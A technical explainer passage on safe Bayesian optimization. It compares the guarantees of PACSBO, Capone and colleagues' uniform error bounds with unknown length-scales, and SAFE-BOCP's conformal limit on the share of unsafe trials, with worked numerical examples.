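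With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is at least the true norm, provided that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all possible random functions. The guarantee depends mainly on that condition. Generating more functions shrinks the allowance because it makes the estimate of the average more precise, but the functions are not observations of the pump, and the average depends on how many bumps the designer allows and how high they can be. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail, especially if the true norm is large, there are few measurements and the bumps are too low. Their theorem covers only the norm, and they leave the proof of safety to future work.

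One PACSBO test used bumps that were deliberately too low for a function with a norm of 2. SafeOpt with a norm of 0.4 made unsafe trials, while PACSBO stayed safe. The paper notes that the theorem is of little use with such low bumps, so the neural network's prediction probably kept PACSBO safe.

#### A proof of safety, with a prior

Tokmak and colleagues (2025) supply the missing proof. They assume that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. This resembles the most favourable assumption for neural-network ensembles, under which the real system is one more member. The algorithm can then use a high quantile of the random norms instead of their average. With 1,000 random functions and the paper's settings, it uses roughly the 922nd smallest norm, or the neural network's estimate if that is higher.

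With confidence 1 − κ, the theorem guarantees that all trials are jointly safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the allowed chance of underestimating the norm and δ accounts for the noise. The experiments use κ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so the proven lower bound is 89.1%, compared with 99% for SafeOpt with a known norm.

The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is essentially Bayesian, because the assumption puts a prior on the true function, which is fixed and comes from a process nobody can sample. In a test on 200 generated functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm twice, well within the allowed 10%. But those functions were also random sums of bumps, so the test doesn't show how the algorithm performs on other kinds of function.

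The algorithm adjusted policies that had been trained in a slightly different simulator, and it improved the reward on all six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot, without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a small norm often ran unsafe trials, and with a large norm it mostly explored too little or stopped early. On a real rotating pendulum, the algorithm ran 30 trials, all safe, and improved the controller significantly.

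These tests used a version that also estimates separate norms in small cubes around each trial, because the function may be smoother there than overall. The proof applies the theorem to each region separately, but the algorithm picks its next trial from all regions, which brings back the selection problem. With three cubes per trial, the pendulum test had 91 regions after 30 trials. An 89.1% guarantee for each region doesn't imply the same guarantee for all of them together.

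### Allowing for unknown length-scales

Both the norm and σ depend on the kernel's length-scale, and designers usually pick the value that makes the data most likely. With few measurements, long and short length-scales may explain the data almost equally well. In the tank example, with one measurement at the usual height, σ 0.46 metres away is 0.25 if the length-scale is 2 metres and 0.76 if it is 0.5 metres. Choosing 2 metres when the correct value is 0.5 makes the margin about three times too small.

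In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) put a prior on the length-scale, update it with the data, and find a range that contains the true value with probability 1 − δ. They calculate σ with the shortest length-scale in the range and enlarge β to cover the others. If a bound for a known length-scale holds with probability 1 − ρ, the new bound holds at all states with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

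The enlarged β can be very large. For a length-scale between 0.5 and 2 metres, the theorem adds a term to the scaling factor for how much the prediction could change with the length-scale, then doubles the sum. If the tank's single measurement were 1 centimetre, the added term would be 20. With a scaling factor of 5.26 for a known length-scale, as in the earlier grid example, the margin 0.46 metres from the measurement would be about 38 centimetres, compared with about 5 centimetres from the prior without any data. The designer can replace the extra term with a smaller value after checking how much the predictions differ, but the guarantee then depends on those checks.

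Capone and colleagues consider the theoretical value of β impractical and set it to 2 in their experiments, so the theorem does not cover those results. The shorter length-scale still helps. With 5,000 training points from a robot arm, 2% of test points fell outside their band, compared with 98% for a standard Gaussian process. With 450 training points on house prices, the figures were 35% and 48%. A uniform bound should contain every true value, so 35% is poor, although part of it may come from noise in the test points, which the theorem does not cover.

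On a simulated robot arm with only 10 training points, the method kept the tracking error within its target, while a standard Gaussian process did not. The theorem also requires that the true function is drawn from a Gaussian process whose length-scale comes from the chosen prior. Capone and colleagues say that no direct frequentist equivalent exists, and consider this an argument for the Bayesian approach.

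### Accepting a share of unsafe trials

A designer who accepts some unsafe trials can drop the assumptions about the function. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) limit the share of unsafe trials in a run to a chosen α, whatever the function. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, works like SafeOpt but adjusts β after each trial.

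The algorithm keeps a counter that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one. Suppose a run has 50 trials, α is 30%, the paper's update rate is 2 and the counter starts at 0. An unsafe trial then adds 1.45 and a safe one subtracts 0.55. When the counter is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm may use only the settings known to be safe at the start. Between 0 and 1, β is finite and falls as the counter falls. At 0 or below, β is zero and there is no margin.

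If an unsafe trial raises the counter from 0 to 1.45, the next trial has to use one of the initial settings. That trial lowers the counter to 0.90, and β is then about 1.6. After another safe trial, β is 0.45, and after a third it is zero. The algorithm therefore becomes less cautious until a trial is unsafe, then more cautious again. Since the counter can never rise much above 1, the number of unsafe trials can't exceed 15 in 50. This limit involves no probability, as long as the initial settings are safe and the feedback has no noise.

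Because the counter starts below 1, even the first trial can be unsafe. The argument therefore works only if more than one unsafe trial is allowed per run. With the numbers above, α must be at least 3%, so the method can't replace SafeOpt where even one failure is unacceptable.

Noisy feedback can make an unsafe trial look safe, so SAFE-BOCP counts a trial as unsafe unless its measured score is above the threshold by a margin. For 25 trials, 90% confidence and Gaussian noise, this margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The method again needs an assumption, this time a limit on how often large noise values occur. The designer can estimate that limit from recorded noise, which slightly lowers the confidence level.

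Zhang and colleagues compared the two algorithms in a simulation where the assumed length-scale was three times too long. SafeOpt used the norm calculated for the correct kernel, and its target was zero unsafe trials, but its share of unsafe trials exceeded 30% for a significant part of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below 30% throughout. It also found a better solution, reaching 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25.

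The guarantee concerns the number of unsafe trials, not their severity, so a score slightly below the threshold counts the same as a crash. In one of the paper's applications, a film recommender, a trial is unsafe if the user rates the recommended film below 4 out of 5.
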